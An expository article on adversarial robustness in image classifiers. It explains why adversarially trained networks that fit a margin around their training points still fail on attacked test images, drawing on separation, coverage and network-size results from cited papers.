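# Robust memorisation and robustness on new data: why a margin around training points does not protect test points

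## What do robust fitting and robust generalisation mean?

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "panda" or "ship". Training adjusts the function's internal numbers until it labels a collection of examples correctly, in the hope that it will do the same for new pictures. Classifiers that do well on new pictures can still fail on pictures that differ from correctly labelled ones by amounts nobody would notice. The field of adversarial robustness studies these failures and ways to prevent them.

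*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example using the image classifier GoogLeNet. The researchers changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, choosing for each value whether to move it up or down. This change corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical, but GoogLeNet classified the altered copy as a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

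Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had made the discovery a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. They altered photographs that the classifier AlexNet had recognised correctly so that it labelled them "ostrich", and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large made it wrong every time.

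An obvious remedy is to train the classifier on altered pictures as well, but this protects the training pictures much better than new ones. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) note in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that such methods can reach nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, while every existing method leaves a large error on attacked test images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) still lists this gap as a persistent challenge. Explaining it requires exact definitions of "small change", "protected" and "new example".

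### Norms and perturbation sets

A picture with $d$ pixel values is a point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space, and a perturbation is a vector $\delta$ added to it. A norm gives that vector a size. Three norms matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The vector $(3,-4)$ has $\ell_1$ norm 7, $\ell_2$ norm 5 and $\ell_\infty$ norm 4. The ball $B_p(x,r)$ contains every point at $\ell_p$ distance at most $r$ from $x$. In the plane it is a diamond for $\ell_1$, a disc for $\ell_2$ and a square for $\ell_\infty$. The perturbation set is the set of points an attacker may substitute for an input, and below it is always such a ball.

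Experiments on CIFAR-10 commonly use the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, as in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. The file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker move every number independently by up to eight levels. A red value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. Because the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest change, the total change can be large. If every value moves by the full eight levels, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 96. Even if only whole-number values are allowed, the ball around a typical image contains up to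 $17^{3072}$ images, a number with 3,780 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

The ball is an imperfect approximation of a vaguer idea: changes that leave the content of the picture alone. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people no longer gave the original label to some attacked images inside the 8/255 ball.

### Robust error on training data and on new data

Let $f$ be a classifier and $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ its training examples with their labels. The robust training error at radius $r$ is the share of training examples whose ball contains at least one misclassified point:

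$$\widehat{R}_r(f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\{\text{some } x'\in B_p(x_i,r)\text{ has } f(x')\neq y_i\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. At $r=0$ the formula gives the ordinary training error, and increasing $r$ never lowers this error. A classifier robustly memorises the training set at radius $r$ when $\widehat{R}_r(f)=0$, which means that it assigns each training example's label to every point in the ball of radius $r$ around that example.

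For new data, a probability takes the place of the average. If examples come from a distribution $\mathcal D$, the robust test error is

$$R_r(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\text{some } x'\in B_p(x,r)\text{ has } f(x')\neq y\big],$$

and the robust generalisation gap is $R_r(f)-\widehat R_r(f)$. Suppose a classifier has a misclassified point in the balls of 2% of its training examples and in the balls of 45% of fresh ones. Its gap is 43 percentage points.

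To avoid either error, a classifier must give the correct label, not just a stable one. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything never changes its answer under attack, but it mislabels every ship. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier robust at a point if its answer is constant on the ball around that point, and astute if the answer is also correct. The margin of a point is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly and the margin at $x$ exceeds $r$, it makes no errors in the ball of radius $r$ around $x$.

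Researchers usually estimate these quantities because computing them exactly is NP-hard in general, as Prach and Lampert (2024) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. For large networks, they use an attack that searches each ball for an error. An attack can miss errors that exist, so the measured robust error on a set of images may be too low but not too high. Researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to keep the underestimate small. A measured gap is the difference between two such underestimates, so it may be too large or too small.

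Many papers report robust accuracy, which is one minus robust error. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the gap as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, usually measured under a ten-step attack. This is the same gap as robust test error minus robust training error, estimated on a finite test set. More and colleagues measure the largest squared loss within the ball instead of counting errors.

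### Separation and the robustness ratio

How large a radius could any classifier hope to withstand? The limit depends on how close together examples with different labels lie. The separation $s$ of a data set is the smallest such distance:

$$s=\min\{\|x_i-x_j\|_p : y_i\neq y_j\}.$$

If two examples with different labels are a distance $s$ apart, their midpoint lies $s/2$ from each. When $r\ge s/2$, the midpoint belongs to both balls and would need both labels, so no classifier can robustly memorise the data at such a radius. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) uses balls that exclude their boundary. With that definition, robust memorisation at exactly $r=s/2$ is impossible only for continuous functions, which include neural networks' numerical outputs.

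The robustness ratio compares the required radius with this limit:

$$\rho=\frac{r}{s/2}=\frac{2r}{s}.$$

The ratio lies between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues measured a smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.212 between differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images. Half of that is 0.106, so the usual radius of 0.031 gives a ratio of about 0.3. The ratio is a better measure of the difficulty than the radius alone because it does not depend on the units. Kim and colleagues note that multiplying all the data by a constant $c$ multiplies both $r$ and $s$ by $c$, and that dividing a network's first-layer weights by $c$ makes it fit the rescaled data just as before.

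Papers define "separation" differently, so comparisons between them can be off by a factor of two. Kim and colleagues define their separation constant as half the smallest distance, so their ratio of radius to separation is already $\rho$. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) and *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) use the full distance, so their ratio goes up to one half, and doubling it gives $\rho$. Yang and colleagues call data $r$-separated when different classes lie at least $2r$ apart, so their $r$ is a limit on the radius. Below, separation means the full distance $s$, and $\rho$ means $2r/s$.

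Two details affect comparisons of separation. Egosi and colleagues measure separation in the $\ell_2$ norm by default, even when the ball uses another norm, whereas the definition above uses one norm for both. Also, the separation of a training set can be larger than that of the distribution behind it, because adding examples can reduce but not increase the distance between the nearest dog and the nearest cat. Theorems about new data therefore assume a separation between all possible examples of the two classes.

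### Adversarial training

Training methods work by lowering a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that grows as the network's output at $x$ departs from the label $y$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A count of errors would not do, since it jumps between whole numbers and gives no slope to follow. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

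$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le r} L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the perturbation that most increases the loss on example $i$ while the weights are held fixed. Training then adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small, which is the outer minimum and serves as the defence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states the objective as an expectation over the whole data distribution. Because only a sample is available in practice, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) writes it as a sum over training examples. The sum contains no term for pictures outside the training set, and the robust generalisation gap measures how much worse the model resists attacks on those pictures than on the training examples.

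To approximate the inner maximum, the attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every pixel value, the gradient's sign tells whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The attack behind the panda picture moves each value once, by the full radius, in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

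The operation $\Pi$ returns the point to the ball if a step takes it outside. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each value separately. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point in a ball of radius 8 on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel's original red value is 120, for example, the random start might move it to 125. If the gradient then stays positive, the first step raises the value to 127. The second would raise it to 129, but clipping returns it to 128, the maximum allowed, where it stays for the remaining steps.

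After the attack, the training method treats the perturbed image as an ordinary example and takes a gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on attacked examples still falls steadily. That loss is measured only at the points the attack found, and the ball may contain points with higher loss.

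### Networks, capacity and smoothness

A ReLU network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, and every layer but the last then replaces negative results by zero, an operation written $\sigma(u)=\max(0,u)$. A very small network with one input computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(x-1)+\sigma(-x-1).$$

This function is zero from −1 to 1 and rises with slope 1 on either side. A rule that assigns the label A whenever $f(x)$ is below 0.5 therefore assigns it to every point within distance 1 of a training example at 0.

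Depth is the number of layers, which is two here. Width is the largest number of units in any hidden layer (a layer before the last), which is also two here. The parameters are the weights and biases. The hidden layer has two of each, and the output layer has two weights and one bias, which makes seven in total. The output bias is zero, so Yu and colleagues, who count only non-zero parameters, would get six, while Kim and colleagues, who count zeros too, would get seven. This difference matters when comparing bounds on network size.

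Capacity refers loosely to how rich a set of functions a network can represent. Parameter count and width are rough measures of it. A more precise measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3. They can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have at least one of sixteen labellings that no such classifier can produce.

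The Lipschitz constant measures the smoothness of a function $f$. It is the smallest $L$ for which $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|$ holds for all pairs of inputs, and its value depends on the norm. The small network above has Lipschitz constant 1, while $f(x)=10x$ has constant 10, so changing its input by 0.1 changes its output by 1. For a deep network, Szegedy and colleagues multiply the constants of the layers to get an upper bound. A small bound rules out large jumps in the output, but a network can have a large bound without making any such jumps.

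When a classifier is smooth, a confident answer at a point guarantees a margin around it. Suppose the sign of $f(x)$ decides between two labels and $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Within distance $r$ of $x$, the output can change by at most $Lr$, so if $|f(x)|$ exceeds $Lr$, the label stays the same on the whole ball. Prach and Lampert use a version for many classes. If a network's vector of class scores has $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant 1, and the correct class leads every other by more than $\sqrt2\,r$, no $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $r$ can change the label. The factor is $\sqrt2$ because a perturbation can lower one score while raising another. The guarantee can be established without running an attack, but it depends on the scores at the point in question, and a wide lead at every training example does not ensure one at a new example.

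## Why does a margin around training points not protect new points?

Robust memorisation constrains a classifier's answers only inside the balls around the training points. Suppose the training examples are pictures of cats and ships, and no cat's ball of radius $r$ overlaps a ship's. Consider a classifier that answers "ship" inside the ball around each training ship and "cat" everywhere else. Its robust training error is zero, because it answers "ship" throughout the ships' balls and "cat" throughout the cats' balls. But it labels a new picture of a ship correctly only if the picture falls inside the ball around a training ship. If none does, and half of all new pictures show ships, the classifier answers "cat" for every new picture and mislabels half of them, even without an attack.

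Trained networks do not behave like this classifier, since they label most new pictures correctly. But the example shows that zero robust training error, on its own, implies nothing about new examples. Any protection new examples have must come from nearby training examples or from how the training method assigns labels in the space between the balls.

### Two ways to fail on a new example

A test example adds to the robust test error in either of two cases. The classifier may mislabel the example itself, or it may label the example correctly and mislabel another point in its ball. In symbols,

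$$R_r(f)=\Pr[f(x)\neq y]+\Pr[f(x)=y,\text{ but } f(x')\neq y\text{ for some }x'\in B_p(x,r)].$$

The first term is the ordinary test error, and it is already large for the default-label classifier. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct a classifier whose errors fall almost entirely in the second term. They start from a classifier $g$ that labels nearly every new example correctly but that small perturbations often fool, and they overwrite its answers inside the training balls:

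$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x\in B_p(x_i,r)\text{ for some training example } x_i,\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This definition is consistent if the classes lie more than $2r$ apart, since balls with different labels cannot overlap. The classifier $f$ has zero robust training error. Its ordinary test error is no higher than $g$'s, because a new example inside a training ball must belong to that ball's class. Around a new example far from the training set, $f$ and $g$ agree, so every perturbation that makes $g$ misclassify the example also makes $f$ misclassify it.

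Adversarially trained networks fail in both ways. Yang and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031. It mislabelled 16.5% of test images outright, and a ten-step attack overturned the correct label on another 40%. Under that attack it labelled only 43.5% of test images correctly, compared with about 93% of training images. The proportions vary with the data. On Restricted ImageNet, a selection of classes from a large photograph collection, a network trained by the same method at radius 0.005 mislabelled 9.7% of test images outright and was vulnerable to attack on a further 8.1%.

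### When a training margin does carry over

A training margin protects a new example that lies close enough to a training example with the same label. Let $x$ be a new example with label $y$, and let $x_i$ be the nearest training example with that label, at distance $c$ in the norm that limits the attacker. If the classifier gives the label $y$ to every point within $\mu$ of $x_i$, where $\mu>c$, then it gives $y$ to every point within $\mu-c$ of $x$.

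The proof needs only the triangle inequality. If $x'$ lies within $\mu-c$ of $x$, then

$$\|x'-x_i\|\le\|x'-x\|+\|x-x_i\|\le(\mu-c)+c=\mu,$$

so $x'$ lies in the region where the classifier answers $y$. If the condition holds for 99% of new examples at a given radius, the robust test error at that radius is at most 1%.

Without knowing more about the classifier, we can't guarantee a new point a margin larger than $\mu-c$. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line, with a training point labelled "ship" at 0 and $\mu=1$, and the classifier labels everything farther than 1 from that point "cat". A new ship at 0.7 has $c=0.7$, so its margin is only 0.3.

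To withstand attacks of radius $r$, a new example therefore needs a training margin of at least $r+c$. Most experiments train and test at the same radius. If training secures exactly that radius and no more, the condition requires $c=0$, so it covers only test pictures that are identical to training pictures. A larger training margin helps up to a limit. Since $\mu$ cannot exceed half the separation for all examples, $c$ can be at most

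$$\frac s2-r=(1-\rho)\frac s2.$$

On CIFAR-10 this comes to 0.106 − 0.031 = 0.075.

CIFAR-10 test images lie much farther from the training images than the permitted 0.075. Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label and measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. About nine in ten training images carry a different random label, so this approximates the distance to the nearest training image of any kind. It averaged 0.475, more than six times the permitted distance. With the true labels, the average distance to the nearest training image of another class was almost the same, at 0.479. This suggests that $\ell_\infty$ distance between raw pixels carries little information about what a picture shows. The coverage condition can protect few, if any, CIFAR-10 test images, so a network that withstands attacks on 43.5% of them must do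 so for other reasons.

### What coverage costs

More training examples would bring $c$ down, but the number required grows very fast with the dimension. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $c$ is a cube with side $2c$ and volume $(2c)^d$. Pictures with $d$ values between 0 and 1 lie in a unit cube of volume 1, so covering that cube takes at least

$$\left(\frac1{2c}\right)^d$$

balls. A regular grid achieves this number when $1/(2c)$ is whole. For $c=0.1$, it takes 5 points to cover a line segment, 25 to cover a square and $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, to cover the cube in ten dimensions. For $c=0.075$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of points has more than 2,500 digits. The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 images.

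Covering the whole cube is more than the argument requires, since new examples appear only where the distribution puts them. Prach and Lampert prove a version for random samples. Suppose the data lie in the unit cube and some classifier withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $2r$. Then $37\lceil 1/(2r)\rceil^d$ random training examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius $r$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

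We can divide the cube into $K=\lceil 1/(2r)\rceil^d$ cells with sides no longer than $2r$. A new example that shares a cell with a training example lies within $2r$ of it. The two have the same label, because different classes must lie at least $4r$ apart for a classifier to withstand perturbations of size $2r$. After an attack of size $r$, the new example is at most $3r$ from that training example and at least $3r$ from any example of another class, so the attack cannot bring it closer to another class than to that training example.

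This leaves the risk that the new example falls in a cell without training examples. For a cell of probability $q$ and a sample of size $n$, that risk is $q(1-q)^n$, which never exceeds $1/(en)$, where $e\approx2.718$. Summed over all $K$ cells, the risk is at most $K/(en)$, or just under 1% when $n=37K$. The number of random examples needed is therefore a constant times the covering number, and it still grows exponentially in $d$.

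### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Photographs occupy only a small part of the cube. According to a common hypothesis, they lie near a surface whose dimension $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Pictures of a single object that can only turn and grow brighter, for example, form a two-dimensional surface however many pixels they have. The number of examples needed to cover such a surface depends on $k$, not $d$, so covering it seems to take far fewer examples than covering the cube.

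Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, show why covering the surface is not enough. An attacker can push a picture off the surface in any of the remaining $d-k$ directions, so a robust classifier must be right throughout the tube of points within $r$ of the surface. They prove that balls of radius $r$ around a fixed number of samples fill a share of the tube's volume that approaches zero as $d-k$ grows.

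For a flat square, the share of the tube that the balls cover shrinks quickly as the dimension $d$ grows. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell place samples on a grid just dense enough for the balls of radius $r$ to cover the whole square. For $k=2$, their upper bound on the share of the tube inside the balls is $\pi/d$. The bound is 31% in ten dimensions, 3% in 100 and 0.1% in 3,072. The share is small because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its edge, so most points of the tube are almost $r$ away from the square. A point at height $0.99r$ above the square lies in a sample's ball only if the spot directly below it is within $0.14r$ of the sample. In high dimensions, correctness on the training balls therefore leaves a network unconstrained in nearly all of the tube, although the network may well be right there.

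Larger balls cover the tube better. If training achieves the largest possible margin, $s/2$, the coverage condition allows a distance $c$ of up to $s/2-r$ between a point on the surface and the nearest sample. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier tolerates twice that distance. An attacked point lies at most $r+c$ from some sample of its own class and at least $s-r$ from every sample of another, so the label is correct if $r+c\le s-r$, or equivalently $c\le 2(s/2-r)$. The nearest-neighbour rule tolerates more because it extends each label halfway to the closest sample of another class, whereas a ball stops at a fixed radius.

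On a $k$-dimensional surface, doubling the spacing divides the number of samples by about $2^k$. For two parallel flat patches in the $\ell_2$ norm, the calculation shows that correctness on the training balls requires

$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right)^k$$

times as many samples as nearest neighbours. With $\rho=0.5$ and $k=10$, the factor is about 135. The comparison assumes the worst of the ball-based method, namely that it may be wrong at every point outside the balls, like the default-label classifier.

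Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested adversarial training on two parallel squares. The squares had sides of 20 and lay 2 apart, and balls of radius 1 around 450 training points were enough to cover both. The test points were the centres of the grid cells, the places farthest from any training point. After adversarial training at radius 1, attacks smaller than 1 still made the networks misclassify test points, and even smaller attacks succeeded as the researchers added dimensions. A nearest-neighbour classifier classified all the attacked points correctly. Training on 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but they remained less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

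The advantage of nearest neighbours is less clear on real images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed perturbations of size 0.5 to fool an adversarially trained network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. These reduced the network's accuracy to zero, while nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy. When they designed an attack for nearest neighbours, it fooled that classifier and left the network's answers unchanged. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), they kept the network but replaced the ball around each training example with the region closer to that example than to any other. They reported better robustness than earlier methods on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

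### Distance and margin in trained networks

If coverage matters in practice, attacks should succeed more often on test images far from the training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this on adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each test image, they computed the average distance to the five nearest training images, comparing a network's internal representations of the images because pixel distance reflects content poorly. They attacked only images the network had labelled correctly. On all three sets, the attack success rate tended to rise with distance.

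Distance from the training images in the network's representation accounts for only part of the vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast of MNIST test digits to 70%, which barely changed their distances to the training images. The network still labelled 98.4% of the digits correctly, but attacks now succeeded on 82% of the correctly labelled digits, up from 9.7%, even though the researchers had shrunk the permitted perturbation in proportion.

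A wide margin around training points does not ensure robustness on new points either. Prach and Lampert trained a network with Lipschitz constant 1 that gave almost every CIFAR-10 training image a guaranteed $\ell_2$ margin of 1, about seven times the radius of 36/255 commonly used in such experiments. The network did much worse on test images than on training images at every radius.

### Why a robust classifier can exist and training can miss it

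Yang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ separation between classes in CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. In all four, the classes were more than twice the usual radius apart.

| Image set | Radius $r$ | Closest training images of different classes ($s$) | Closest test and training images of different classes | Robustness ratio $\rho=2r/s$ |
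|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN. They also depend on the chosen radius. For example, Zhang and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST, which raises the ratio to 0.81.

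Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists. Let $A$ and $B$ contain all possible examples of two classes, at separation $s$, and let $d_A(x)$ and $d_B(x)$ be the distances from $x$ to the nearest point of each. Li and colleagues define

$$f^*(x)=\frac{d_B(x)-d_A(x)}{d_A(x)+d_B(x)}$$

and choose class $A$ when the result is positive. The function equals 1 on $A$ and −1 on $B$. If an attacker moves an example of $A$ by a distance $t<s/2$, then $d_A\le t$ and $d_B\ge s-t>t$, so the result stays positive. The same argument works for $B$, which makes the robust test error zero at every radius below $s/2$.

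The function is also smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/s$, because $d_A+d_B$ never falls below $s$. Yang and colleagues had earlier divided $d_B-d_A$ by the constant $s$ instead, which gives the same decisions and the same Lipschitz bound. They concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data and attributed the shortfall to current training methods.

This construction requires the complete sets $A$ and $B$, but a learner has only a sample. Replacing $A$ and $B$ with the training examples turns $f^*$ into the nearest-neighbour classifier. That classifier robustly memorises the sample at every radius below half the sample's separation, but it has no guarantee on new examples unless the sample covers them. Yang and colleagues note that the two classifiers differ on any finite sample, and acknowledge that the full classes may be closer together than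 their measurements show.

Yang and colleagues let some networks train with access to the test set to show that ordinary networks can be both accurate and robust on these images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 99.99% robust accuracy, while the same architecture and training objective gave 41.8% without the test images. The architecture can therefore represent a classifier that is robust on those images, but training on the training set alone did not produce it. The experiment is weak evidence about images outside both sets, because the test images had become training images. A network of practical size may still be unable to approximate $f^*$ everywhere, since Li and colleagues prove that some separated data require a network of size exponential in $d$.

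In some problems, no learning method can find the robust classifier from the sample. In an example by Prach and Lampert, each input is a string of values +1 and −1 followed by one tiny number, whose sign gives the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the string. A classifier that knows this function can ignore the tiny number and withstand any perturbation smaller than 1. A learner sees labels only for the strings in its sample, which don't help it predict the label of any other string. It can still classify every unperturbed input correctly by reading the tiny number, but an attacker can set that number to zero. If the sample contains at most one in 64 of the possible strings, any learner's robust accuracy is below 51% on average over the possible functions.

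Training can also fail to find a robust rule that is simple to state. Li and Li analyse inputs made of several patches. One patch contains a signal and the others contain random noise. The signal is a fixed vector of length $\alpha$ whose sign gives the label. A classifier that reads this sign withstands perturbations almost as large as $\alpha$. Li and Li prove that adversarial training of a two-layer network does not find this rule when the attack radius is just below $\alpha$. During training, the attack shrinks the signal almost to nothing but leaves the noise unchanged. The network first learns part of the signal and then fits the noise that identifies each training example. Its robust training error and ordinary test error approach zero, but its robust test error is at least about one half because new examples contain different noise.

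In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, 98.5% ordinary test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. The attack radius was equal to $\alpha$, which let the attacker erase the signal completely, so no classifier could exceed 50% robust test accuracy. The theorem is stronger evidence because it uses a slightly smaller radius, at which a robust classifier exists.

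## How large must a network be to fit training data robustly?

Training can find a robust fit only if the network is large enough to represent one. The size needed depends on the number of training examples $N$, the number of values in each input, $d$, and the robustness ratio $\rho$. Bounds on this size don't involve training. An upper bound comes from a construction that turns any data set of $N$ examples into a network that fits it robustly. A lower bound comes from a specially designed data set that no smaller network can fit robustly.

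The bounds ignore constant factors. $O(N)$ means at most some constant times $N$, and $\Omega(N)$ means at least some constant times $N$. A tilde, as in $\tilde O(N)$, means the bound also ignores logarithmic factors.

### Fitting the points alone

At radius zero, the task is ordinary memorisation, which takes few parameters. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) prove that a network of width 12 can use $\tilde O(\sqrt N)$ parameters to fit any $N$ points separated by a minimum distance, provided the input dimension $d$ is at most of order $\sqrt N$. For 50,000 points, $\sqrt N$ is about 224.

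So few numbers can record so many labels because each number is very long. The construction has three stages:

1. The first layer projects all points onto a line and stretches the line until any two points are at least 2 apart. Rounding down then gives every point its own whole number.
2. The next layers divide the line into roughly $\sqrt N$ intervals with roughly $\sqrt N$ points each. For each interval, the weights store two long integers. One strings together the rounded positions of the points in the interval, and the other strings together their labels.
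3. For a given input, the last layers read the stored positions one after another. When a position matches the input, they output the label stored at the same place in the other integer.

Suppose an interval contains points at 12, 47 and 83 with labels 3, 1 and 2. In decimal digits, the network stores the positions as the integer 124783 and the labels as 312. An input at 47.4 matches the second position, so the network outputs the second label, 1.

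Each weight needs about $\sqrt N$ bits, so the network still stores about $N$ bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with fewer parameters than points must have weights this long. They also note that the parameter count is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A network with $P$ parameters has a VC dimension of at most order $P^2$, so it cannot produce every labelling of $N$ points unless $P$ is at least of order $\sqrt N$.

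A more recent result describes the trade-off between width and depth. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, consider $N$ points in the unit ball, at least $\delta$ apart, with $C$ possible labels. For a fixed dimension, they construct networks of width $W$ and depth $L$ that satisfy

$$W^2L^2\log W=O\big(N(\log(1/\delta)+\log C)\big).$$

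Apart from the logarithm, doubling the width therefore halves the depth. They also prove that $W^2L^2$ must be at least of order $N\log C/(\log N+\log C)$. If $1/\delta$ and $C$ both grow like powers of $N$, suitable choices of width and depth bring $W^2L^2$ down to order $N$, matching the lower bound. With few labels, a logarithmic gap remains between the two bounds.

### Why compact networks are fragile

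These networks lose their robustness in the first step, when they project all the data onto a line. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures, each with 3,072 values. If those values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the pictures lie in a cube whose longest distance is $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$, so their projections span at most that length. At least two neighbouring projections must therefore lie within $55.4/49{,}999\approx0.0011$ of each other.

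An attacker can move one of these pictures by 0.0011 in the $\ell_2$ norm and give it exactly the same projected position as the other. The later layers receive only this position, so the network gives both pictures the same output and must misclassify one of them if their labels differ. By comparison, the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 permits perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74.

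Stretching the line does not help, because it magnifies the perturbation as much as the gap. It also creates another weakness, because an input no longer matches its own entry in the stored list once a perturbation moves its stretched position by more than two units, even if it has not reached another point's entry.

### One bump for each training example

Yu and colleagues avoid the projection by keeping all $d$ input values available in every layer. Their network compares the input with the training examples one at a time. The construction works for any $\ell_\infty$ radius $r$ below half the separation $s$. The labels are the whole numbers $1,2,\dots,C$, and the classifier chooses the label closest to the network's output.

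For training example $x_i$, the network first measures how far the input lies outside the example's ball:

$$D_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big[\sigma(x_{ij}-x_j-r)+\sigma(x_j-x_{ij}-r)\big].$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th value of the example. If the input's $j$-th value is within $r$ of it, both terms are zero. Otherwise one of them equals the amount by which the difference exceeds $r$. The sum is therefore zero in the ball and positive outside it.

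The network then turns this measurement into a bump whose height is the example's label:

$$E_i(x)=y_i\left(1-\frac{D_i(x)}{s-2r}\right).$$

The bump equals $y_i$ on the ball of $x_i$ and falls off outside it. It is zero or below throughout the ball of any example $x_k$ with a different label, because $x_k$ differs from $x_i$ by at least $s$ in some value. Any point in the ball of $x_k$ therefore differs from $x_i$ by at least $s-r$ in that value, so the excess is at least $s-2r$ and $E_i$ is at most zero.

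The output is the largest bump, or zero if all bumps are negative:

$$F(x)=\max\{0,E_1(x),\dots,E_N(x)\}.$$

In the ball of example $i$, that example's bump equals $y_i$, bumps with the same label are no higher, and bumps with other labels are at most zero. The output is therefore exactly $y_i$ throughout the ball, so the network robustly memorises the data.

Suppose each input is a single number, with a label 1 example at 0 and a label 2 example at 4, and let $r=1$, so that $s-2r=2$. The first bump has height 1 between −1 and 1, and the second has height 2 between 3 and 5. At $x=1$ the bumps are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. At $x=3$ they are 0 and 2, so the output is 2. At $x=10$ both are negative and the output is 0.

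A ReLU network can compute the maximum one example at a time. It starts with $M_0=0$ and updates

$$M_i=M_{i-1}+\sigma(E_i-M_{i-1}),$$

which raises the running value only when the new bump is higher. Each example takes two layers, one for the $2d$ excesses and one for the comparison. The widest layers also carry the $d$ input values and the running maximum, which gives a width of $3d+1$. The depth is $2N+1$.

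Yu and colleagues count $(N-1)(12d+5)+2$ non-zero parameters. For $N=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, this comes to

$$49{,}999\times36{,}869+2=1{,}843{,}413{,}133,$$

or about 1.84 billion. The network has 100,001 layers and is 9,217 units wide.

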